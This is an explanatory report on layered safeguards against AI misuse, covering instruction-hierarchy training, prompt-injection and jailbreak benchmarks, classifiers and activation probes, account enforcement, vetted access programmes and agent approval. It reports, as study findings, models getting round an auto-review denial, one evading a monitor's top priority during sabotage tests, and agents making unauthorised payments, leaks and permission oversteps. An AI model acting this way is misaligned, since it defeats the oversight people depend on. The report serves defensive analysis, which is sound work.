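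Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which raises practical difficulties. A model may break a rule because the task was hard rather than because it followed the wrong person, a judge model may give the wrong mark, and the model being trained can earn good marks by refusing everything. The researchers therefore chose very simple rules, such as including a certain word in every answer, so that a short program could mark the answers. During training, an attacking model wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the defending model break the rule, tried it, and revised it.

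The training data included tasks that only looked forbidden, such as revealing a password that a higher-priority message described as not confidential. These tasks were meant to discourage blanket refusals. Without them, the trained model's average helpfulness in safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 on average, compared with 33). The retrained model was slightly worse at ordinary conversation, beating an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

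### Why a system prompt is not a separate barrier

Even after this training, a system prompt works only through the model that refusals also depend on. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats jailbreaks, prompt injection and system prompt extraction as the same kind of failure whenever they make a model act against a higher-priority instruction. If training on conflicting instructions improves resistance to jailbreaks, as the GPT-3.5 result suggests, then handling those conflicts and resisting jailbreaks probably have a common basis in the model.

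System prompts are still useful because a developer can rewrite one in minutes and add rules that the model's training didn't cover. Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy for each type of harm into the system message. With the policy in place, 6.6% of the original GPT-5-Mini's answers were unsafe, compared with 0.7% of the retrained model's, and the retrained model stayed about as helpful. A safety policy in the prompt therefore works better when the model follows the instruction hierarchy well.

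Extra reminders in the prompt help less as the model improves. Repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its other abilities. Similar additions to the retrained model's prompt improved robustness little and reduced its other abilities more, and some made it less robust.

A company that rents a model usually has to rely on instructions in the system prompt. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), which covers chatbots that look up documents before answering, finds that repeating instructions helps only modestly. Repeating them also does nothing about instructions hidden in the documents.

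### What the prompt-injection scores measure

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in its internal tests of the instruction hierarchy. This looks hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, where an attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of success. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

The attacker differs between the tests. In the hierarchy tests, a user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or the application's developer. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a third party puts instructions into content that an agent reads while it writes code, uses tools or operates a computer. The attack succeeds if the agent then does something harmful, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. The first figure is therefore relevant to a company that worries about customers persuading its shopping assistant to break its rules,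 and the second to a company whose agent reads email from strangers.

The two results also differ in that OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's covers 15 attempts. The next table puts them on the same scale by assuming that attempts are independent. It includes OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, where Astra scored 99.79%, because that test is a fairer comparison with Gray Swan's benchmark.

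| Test | Who writes the attack | Success per attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hierarchy tests, Astra | User | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| OpenAI indirect injection, Astra | Third party | 0.21% | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, Astra | Third party | About 0.6% | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5.6 Sol | Third party | About 2.1% | 27.0% |

The number of attempts explains much, but not all, of the difference. Even on the same scale, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded nearly three times as often as OpenAI's indirect ones. One likely reason is that OpenAI's internal tests use GPT-Red, whose methods also shaped Astra's training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is also poor at multi-turn attacks and limited at image-based ones, so a test built on it probably reveals little about either.

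GPT-5-Mini showed a similar gap between internal and outside tests. After hierarchy training, its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark.

Gray Swan's figure may be too optimistic as well. Its 1,810 attacks came from rounds of its prompt-injection arena held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra's answers. Gray Swan also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, and some of the resistance may come from those safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, describes competitions in which people develop new attacks as a unique way to assess security, and its AI centre has studied one with Gray Swan.

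None of these scores measures how often Astra refuses jailbreaks. As Wallace and colleagues point out, a jailbreak often doesn't contradict any earlier instruction, so a model can follow the hierarchy perfectly and still give prohibited help.

### Checking the request, the answer or both

A filter does not depend on the main model's willingness to follow instructions. What it can catch depends on what it reads.

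An input filter can save the compute needed to write an answer, but it has to classify the request before there is an answer to check. An output filter checks the answer, which may make little sense without the request. An exchange classifier checks both together, so it can detect a harmful answer that would look harmless on its own.

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter has to judge unfinished text. Let h(q, a₁ … aₜ) be an exchange classifier's score for the request q and the first t tokens of the answer. The system stops the answer at the first t for which

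h(q, a₁ … aₜ) ≥ u

where u is a threshold that the operator chooses. The user keeps whatever appeared before that point. A lower u stops harmful answers earlier but also interrupts more harmless ones.

### Reading the model's internal state

A filter that works on text is often a second language model, which has to process everything the first one reads and writes. An activation classifier avoids most of this work by using numbers that the main model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear probe, the simple kind of activation classifier that Anthropic uses.

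At each token, the probe takes the list of numbers v from all the model's layers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

z = w · v + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probability that the exchange is harmful is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

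Training a probe is harder than running one, because the training labels show only whether an exchange is harmful as a whole, while the probe has to score every token. Two chemistry conversations might begin with the same innocent sentence before one turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% score on that shared sentence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged z over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a block.

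The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe did almost as well as a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and better than a filter about a third of that size. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the Haiku filter together did better than either alone, because they tended to misjudge different exchanges.

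Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal state is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but attackers can still change the internal state, since the text jailbreaks that Xie and colleagues studied shifted it away from the refusal direction.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a strong filter on every conversation costs a lot, and most conversations are harmless. Developers can instead run a cheap filter on everything and send only the suspicious cases to a stronger one. If the cheap filter costs c₁ per exchange, the strong one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share e of exchanges, then the average cost is

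c₁ + e × c₂

In one of Anthropic's designs, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The two filters together therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second filter on everything. A later design replaced the first filter with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the total to about 5.5%, or about an eighth of what the earlier design used.

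The system can't catch harmful exchanges that the first filter misses. If the first filter sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, stronger filter, and that filter detects 95% of them, the system blocks 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The first filter should therefore have a low threshold for flagging exchanges, since a false alarm only leads to a second check, while a miss lets a harmful exchange through.

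OpenAI's fast classifiers and slower reasoning model for Astra are one such arrangement. Suppose the hospital technician asks Astra for a program that demonstrates the flaw in the file-transfer server, and Astra starts to write it.

1. Fast classifiers check whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them read text and others read Astra's internal state. If any one of them flags it, the conversation goes to the second tier. A request for a birthday poem would normally stop here and reach the user with no further check.
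2. In the second tier, the slower model decides which category of threat the answer falls into, if any, and blocks the answer if the category is high-risk.

In higher-risk uses, an additional activation classifier checks for signs that Astra is about to write something harmful. When it finds them, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer ends; otherwise, the text continues. The pause lets OpenAI use a sensitive classifier without cutting off an answer at every false alarm.

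The first tier classifies requests only by topic. This is easier than judging whether the technician is honest, but it sends many harmless requests to the second tier. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's first stage, which screens directly for attempts to get harmful help.

The second tier can also be stricter than the model. For users without special access, OpenAI uses this tier to restrict some dual-use help that Astra's refusal training allows, such as large-scale searches for security flaws or troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. It might therefore block the technician's request even though the model would have answered it.

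SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused or blocked 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted stopped therefore got a substantive answer. Some of those answers may have carried little risk, and OpenAI may disagree with SecureBio about which requests to refuse, but the result shows that filters do not stop everything an outside expert would.

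### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters than most developers. It introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 as separate checks on input and output. The name comes from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic used to generate artificial training examples. This list would allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. (It is a different document from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.)

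In Anthropic's test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude's own training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The training therefore stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. As with OpenAI's static test, the 86% applies only to attacks designed to get past refusals.

The first version increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

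Later tests revealed a weakness in using separate filters for input and output. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that each seemed harmless, so the input filter did not flag them. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that the output filter did not detect it. In response, Cunningham and colleagues tested three changes in turn. They replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, added a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, and then replaced the added classifier with a probe.

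In the final design, the probe scores every exchange. If its score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% probability of harm, compared with 88% from the probe alone. Adding the classifier can therefore prevent a harmless answer from being blocked when it looks suspicious to the probe.

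People tried to get each of the four systems to answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
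| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. According to Anthropic, the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

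The refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, in which the filters scored real conversations without affecting what users received. Of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe passed on about 550 and the complete system would have refused five (0.05%). Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the version with separate filters that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

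The evidence on robustness is less clear than the table suggests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after about 30 hours of work. If they had found vulnerabilities at random, at the rate for separate filters, their 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the third system in the table, they would have found one or none nearly half the time. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but these results don't prove it. The filters also didn't protect the same Claude model in every test, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

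No one found a universal jailbreak in the final system, but Anthropic's definition is demanding, since the jailbreak must get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions in a subject, and the one vulnerability would seem to meet that definition. The 1,700 hours also do not rule out a stronger attack. In the third system, the rewarded attackers again found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

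### Filters with weaker results

Anthropic built its classifiers for a narrow subject and trained them heavily, so a company that adds a ready-made filter should not expect the same results. In 2025, Yeo and colleagues tested two general-purpose filters with Llama 3.1 8B. They applied OpenAI's moderation tool to both the request and the answer. The other filter, Llama Guard 3, reads the two together.

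The rewording attack that succeeded on 88% of harmful instructions against Llama alone still succeeded on more than half with either filter. OpenAI's tool also considerably increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. These filters have to recognise many kinds of harm, which may be one reason they did worse than Anthropic's. The attack could also try many versions of each request, so its success rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 4.4%.

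Guo and colleagues tried a simpler output filter, in which a second copy of the retrained GPT-5-Mini checked whether each answer respected the instruction hierarchy. The paid attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%, or from about 31 successes to 19. If the filter had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The results were more encouraging in a separate test, where an attacking model trained against the system succeeded less often on every type of task when the filter was in place.

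### What filters and refusals can each do alone

A developer can usually update a filter without retraining the model, and a filter can also be harder to mislead. An attacker's false claim to have permission may change the model's decision, but it does not change what the resulting program can do, so it cannot affect an output filter that reads only the program. OpenAI's first tier may process the claim, but it checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity, and the claim does not change the topic. An exchange classifier and OpenAI's second tier are easier to mislead if they take the user's explanation into account, as they sometimes should.

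An attacker facing a filter needs an input that gets the model to help while keeping the filter's score low. Disguises that keep the score low often make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Even an attack that gets past the filter may therefore give the attacker less reliable help. However, the gap between 49% and 32% suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

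Refusals cover a much wider range of harm than specialized filters do. Anthropic tested its classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's two-tier monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Neither is designed to detect requests for help tracking a former partner's movements. Unless the provider has another filter for such requests, the model's own training is the only safeguard.

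A model can also apply the rules of a particular application. For example, a shop's system prompt can include a rule on whether its assistant should give medical advice, and the model can read and follow that rule. A filter for weapons content does not cover it.

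## What do human review and tiered authorisation add?

The text of a request is the same whether the hospital technician or the robber sends it, but people can use information outside that text. When a monitor flags an account, a provider's staff can examine its history. They can also check who an applicant is before granting stronger capabilities. A person can approve or reject an agent's consequential actions before the agent takes them.

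### Reviewing accounts after the event

OpenAI's automated monitors check activity across an account for signs of misuse. When an account crosses a set threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, have a person look at it. Depending on the findings and the product, the company may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for a trusted access programme, or cut off advanced biology or hacking capabilities. In the most worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account.

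This process can act on requests that a model was right to answer. OpenAI allows a good deal of dual-use work but may still act when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern escalating towards harm. In cybersecurity, the pattern might be repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale. In biology, it might be repeated attempts to get practical help that crosses the company's policy boundary.

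Bayes' rule shows how weak signals can add up. Suppose that about one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. A single request of this kind raises the odds that the user is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which would not justify doing anything. If the requests were independent, the odds after n of them would be

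3ⁿ / 10,000

and nine requests would make the user about twice as likely to be an attacker as not. An attacker can split the task into milder pieces, so that each request is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker. It would then take 23 requests to reach even odds, but splitting a task also means sending more requests.

This calculation is weak because it assumes independence. A professional security tester sends such requests all day, so it would soon classify the tester as malicious too. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field, and says it expanded its trusted access programmes for this reason.

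Account enforcement is also a response to repeated jailbreak attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the account closed. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, which is Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's fixed cybersecurity prompts, an attacker with unlimited independent attempts would almost certainly succeed eventually. If one in ten failed attempts leads the provider to close the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is 48%. If three in ten do, it is 24%. These closure rates are invented, and a provider would rarely close an account after one suspicious message.

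An attacker who can open four accounts raises that 24% to 66%. Enforcement therefore works much better when the provider can link accounts to one person or make new accounts hard to get.

Linking requests to individual users is difficult when one account serves many people, such as when a company builds a product on OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against one abusive user without disrupting the whole application.

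Human review usually comes after the model has answered. That may be soon enough for a long project, such as making a biological weapon, but not when one answer contains a working exploit. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts used in the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

Staff are also unlikely to look at cases that automated monitors rank as unimportant. OpenAI's internal monitoring system assigns a priority to each problem it detects and pages the security team for those with the highest priority. In tests that pushed Astra to carry out sabotage undetected, the model had some success in avoiding the highest priority. The tests involved a misbehaving model rather than a malicious user, but human review of users also depends on automated ranking.

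### A refusal boundary that depends on the account

A ban is a severe response to uncertain evidence, so OpenAI can instead apply Astra's stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk. This milder measure rules out most dual-use hacking help. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context when they check high-risk users, which helps them detect abuse that isn't apparent from any single message.

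Astra has a similar setting for biology that limits its help on a wider range of dual-use requests. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers in OpenAI's test of this setting. If OpenAI applies the setting to someone by mistake, that person loses help with some requests but keeps their account.

Tiered authorisation can also loosen restrictions, as Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, does for verified defenders. It has two levels, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced security assessments. At Astra's launch, OpenAI measured how often its models completed several kinds of security task with standard access and with Daybreak Blue.

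| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit is a program that shows whether someone could use a flaw, which is what the technician wants. Cyber red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to test its defences. With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

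With standard access, Astra completed slightly fewer of these tasks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and with Blue it completed more. A provider can reasonably restrict a more capable model more tightly if legitimate users have another way to get its help.

Daybreak Blue leaves many restrictions in place. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI considers this consistent with its aim of allowing authorised defensive work while restricting everything else. Monitoring continues for approved users, and the most dangerous kinds of help remain blocked.

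The completion rates do not show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the filters around it. According to an older OpenAI help page, Daybreak reduces certain blocks by the surrounding system, but the model itself can still refuse. OpenAI's second-tier monitor normally blocks some dual-use help that Astra itself would give, so loosening the monitor could account for much of the gain.

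OpenAI has since narrowed access to its strongest models. OpenAI says that by the end of November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on Astra only in workspaces also approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. A security team approved only for Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but standard safeguards on Astra, so the 92% in the table no longer applies to that team.

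Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the Codex coding app, it is off by default, and the user must also switch it on. The technician's ordinary programming would therefore still run under the standard safeguards.

### What a provider can check before granting access

Many of the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs got help by falsely claiming to have permission. Vetting lets someone outside the conversation check that claim. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains in unusual detail what the company asks for. Since October 2026, the programme has had three levels of access.

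| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

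The technician wants to confirm a known flaw on a test copy, which probably falls under Defense Access. The hospital would supply its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and attest that it has certain account protections. If the technician applied as an individual, Anthropic would ask for a government ID and perhaps a live selfie.

Red Team Access requires evidence of expertise. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must show that its organisation has a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

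Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a customer's approval letter from before the three levels existed, grants access only for the uses in the customer's application. Under the letter, Anthropic will keep monitoring the customer and may narrow or revoke the access.

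Approval covers only a customer's internal work. A firm that uses Claude to do security work for clients needs separate approval, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model directly. OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak in products for outside users. The six-person help-desk company therefore could not obtain looser access and pass it on. These rules make sense because vetting a company reveals little about the people who will use its product.

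Vetting also cannot establish that a particular request is legitimate. An employee of a verified testing firm could attack a company that never agreed to a test, and the request would look the same as the employee's normal work. Only the firm's own controls, later monitoring or a complaint from the victim would probably reveal the attack.

Verification can also approve the wrong people. OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts, and asked users to verify again. Verification can mistakenly reject honest applicants too. At the time of that fault, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not say why someone had failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

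Vetting is the slowest of these checks, but the delay comes before the work starts. Once the hospital has access, the technician can get an answer as quickly as anyone else.

### Access for biology research

The biology programmes require more information about the applicant's organisation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations that want help with higher-risk biology from the company's mainline models. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and the organisation may use the access only for the purposes in its approved application, such as developing vaccines or diagnostics.

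OpenAI also asks applicants how they protect against threats from their own staff. The terms cover periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and channels for reporting misconduct. The organisation must name a person responsible for handling insider threats and overseeing use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

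The institution therefore does some of the supervision. This makes sense in biology, where a laboratory manager can see things that a software company cannot, such as what an employee is growing and whether it belongs to an approved project. But it relies heavily on the institution's own procedures.

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model, through another route. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company released it in April to select enterprise customers, who had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security controls. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers who build tools for purposes such as early outbreak detection.

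Anthropic authorises access to biology and cybersecurity capabilities separately. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers apply for that model's advanced biology capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in the Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses.

### Approving an agent's actions

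An agent may pay the wrong invoice, or pay one that a stranger slipped into the user's email. The model has nothing obvious to refuse, but the user may know at once that the payment is wrong.

Approval works well when the user is honest, but it does little to stop a malicious user, who will approve the harmful action. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers themselves approved the important steps. Approval can prevent deliberate misuse only if it comes from someone other than the user, such as a colleague who has to agree before the technician's agent runs the exploit.

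Approval also depends on the agent stopping to ask. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells its agents when to ask, for example before a purchase. In the workplace tests described earlier, the policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes but barely changed Astra's, which was already low. The results for particular kinds of outcome are more informative, and the table gives the percentage of tests in which each occurred.

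| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of its data leaks, and it did not reduce Astra's leaks. One likely reason is that a purchase is easy to recognise and to specify in a rule. A leak can happen when an agent attaches the wrong file to a message the user asked for, and the agent may not detect a reason to stop.

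These figures show how agents behaved, not whether a busy person would have noticed a problem. Let a be the share of harmful actions for which the agent asks permission, and r the share of those that the user rejects. Approval then prevents a share

a × r

of the harmful actions. Suppose an agent asks about 60% of them and an attentive user rejects 80% of those, so that approval prevents 48%. The developer then tightens the policy until the agent asks about 95%. If the extra questions make the user careless, and the user now rejects only 40%, approval prevents just 38%.

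Users can easily become careless when nearly every confirmation request is routine. If an agent asks a user to confirm 50 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every 20 days. A confirmation policy should therefore require approval only for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo.

OpenAI uses a second model for some routine decisions. In Codex, this "auto-review" checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted workspace and blocks those it considers unsafe. It can check every such command without fatigue, but it has less information than the user about what the user wants. When OpenAI tested auto-review on its dots agents, it performed slightly worse where it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action, which is a good reason to send such cases to a person.

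The agent must also comply when a reviewer denies an action. In tests that began just after auto-review had denied an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the denial 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried. OpenAI built these tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra was not trained on them.

Long-running agents also raise the question of how long a permission lasts. Dots work on a user's affairs for long periods, and the user may approve something for one task that would be wrong in the next. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without anyone saying so. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. No run included a severe breach. When a permission changed explicitly during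 a task, dots responded correctly in all 17 cases.

Sometimes a person reviews an agent's work after it has started. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a conversation in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can read an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to continue. The monitor stays on if the work resumes. If the agent is running through the API, the monitor stops the task instead of pausing it. OpenAI's misuse monitor blocks high-risk answers without giving the user that choice, because the user may be the one attempting the misuse.

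### Stolen accounts

A looser configuration makes an account more valuable to a thief. Someone who steals the technician's Daybreak login doesn't need a jailbreak for much of the work that the standard safeguards would block. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model for Astra.

The main measure so far is stronger sign-in protections. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* made them compulsory from June 2026 for individuals who use the company's most permissive cyber models. Organisations can instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password or code. Individual members of Daybreak Blue who do not enable the protections get only standard access.

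Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. Organisations with Red Team Access must also use company-controlled devices and carry out background checks. In 2025, Anthropic described hiring outside firms to watch black markets and other sources for leaked credentials.

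Limiting the number of users also lowers the risk of a stolen account. If each account had an independent 1% chance per year of being stolen, an organisation with 75 accounts would have a 53% chance of losing at least one in a year, compared with 22% for an organisation with 25. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the user limit for its level, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

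None of these protections stops an employee from misusing a legitimate account. The seat limits reduce the number of people who could do so, and monitoring may detect the misuse later.

### Privacy

Reviewers need records to investigate, so Anthropic requires most participants in its cyber programme to let it retain their data. Organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can keep it for internal work. A bank or hospital may reasonably hesitate to agree to retention, because conversations about its security flaws would be very useful to an attacker who obtained them.

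Anthropic is preparing to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. For now, its programme is available through Amazon Bedrock only to organisations with a retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of flagged conversations.

OpenAI applies its monitor for unauthorised actions even to customers whose data it has promised not to retain. It cannot always explain to these customers in detail why it paused or ended a conversation, so they have less information to judge whether the agent did anything wrong.

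Individuals also have to hand over identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, collects and holds the document and selfie, and that Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Persona may use the data only to verify identity and improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within set limits. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer objects to handing over a passport to fix a flaw in a product they already control.

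### Small and foreign users

Large organisations find it easier to prove that they are legitimate. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent client work, so a capable firm may be too new or too small to qualify. Independent researchers can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but cannot apply for the higher levels.

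Access is even more restricted in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. An amateur biologist, or a small laboratory without a contract, has no obvious way to get access.

Access can also depend on nationality and location. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict Daybreak in high-risk jurisdictions, and the US government takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access. Governments can also block access to a model entirely. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's main Mythos and Fable models in mid-2026, after saying it had found a way to jailbreak them. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports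 that the government later lifted the controls and that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to Fable 5.

A hospital in a restricted country may run the same flawed server as the technician's hospital. Providers have reason to be cautious, since it may be harder to verify a foreign organisation or act against one that breaks the rules. But the restriction leaves the hospital's patients less protected, and its attackers may be in a country with better access.

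### The reviewers' workload

Most users are harmless, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its monitor flags 90% of the attackers and 0.5% of everyone else. Staff would receive about 5,090 flagged accounts, and fewer than 2% of them would belong to attackers. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost 850 hours.

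A deeper automated review can shorten the list before anyone reads it. If it keeps 90% of the flagged attackers and 5% of the flagged innocent users, staff receive about 330 accounts, roughly a quarter of which belong to attackers, and need 55 hours to read them. However, the two automated stages together miss 19 of the 100 attackers, and staff won't review those accounts unless another signal flags them.

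The invented figures illustrate why OpenAI uses human reviewers only in certain cases. They also illustrate the danger of overloading those reviewers. In this example, three out of four users they review are innocent, so they may start to assume that every user is.

Vetting applicants takes work, and stricter standard safeguards probably add to it by leading more legitimate users to apply. In October 2026, Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

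## How much protection do the layers give together?

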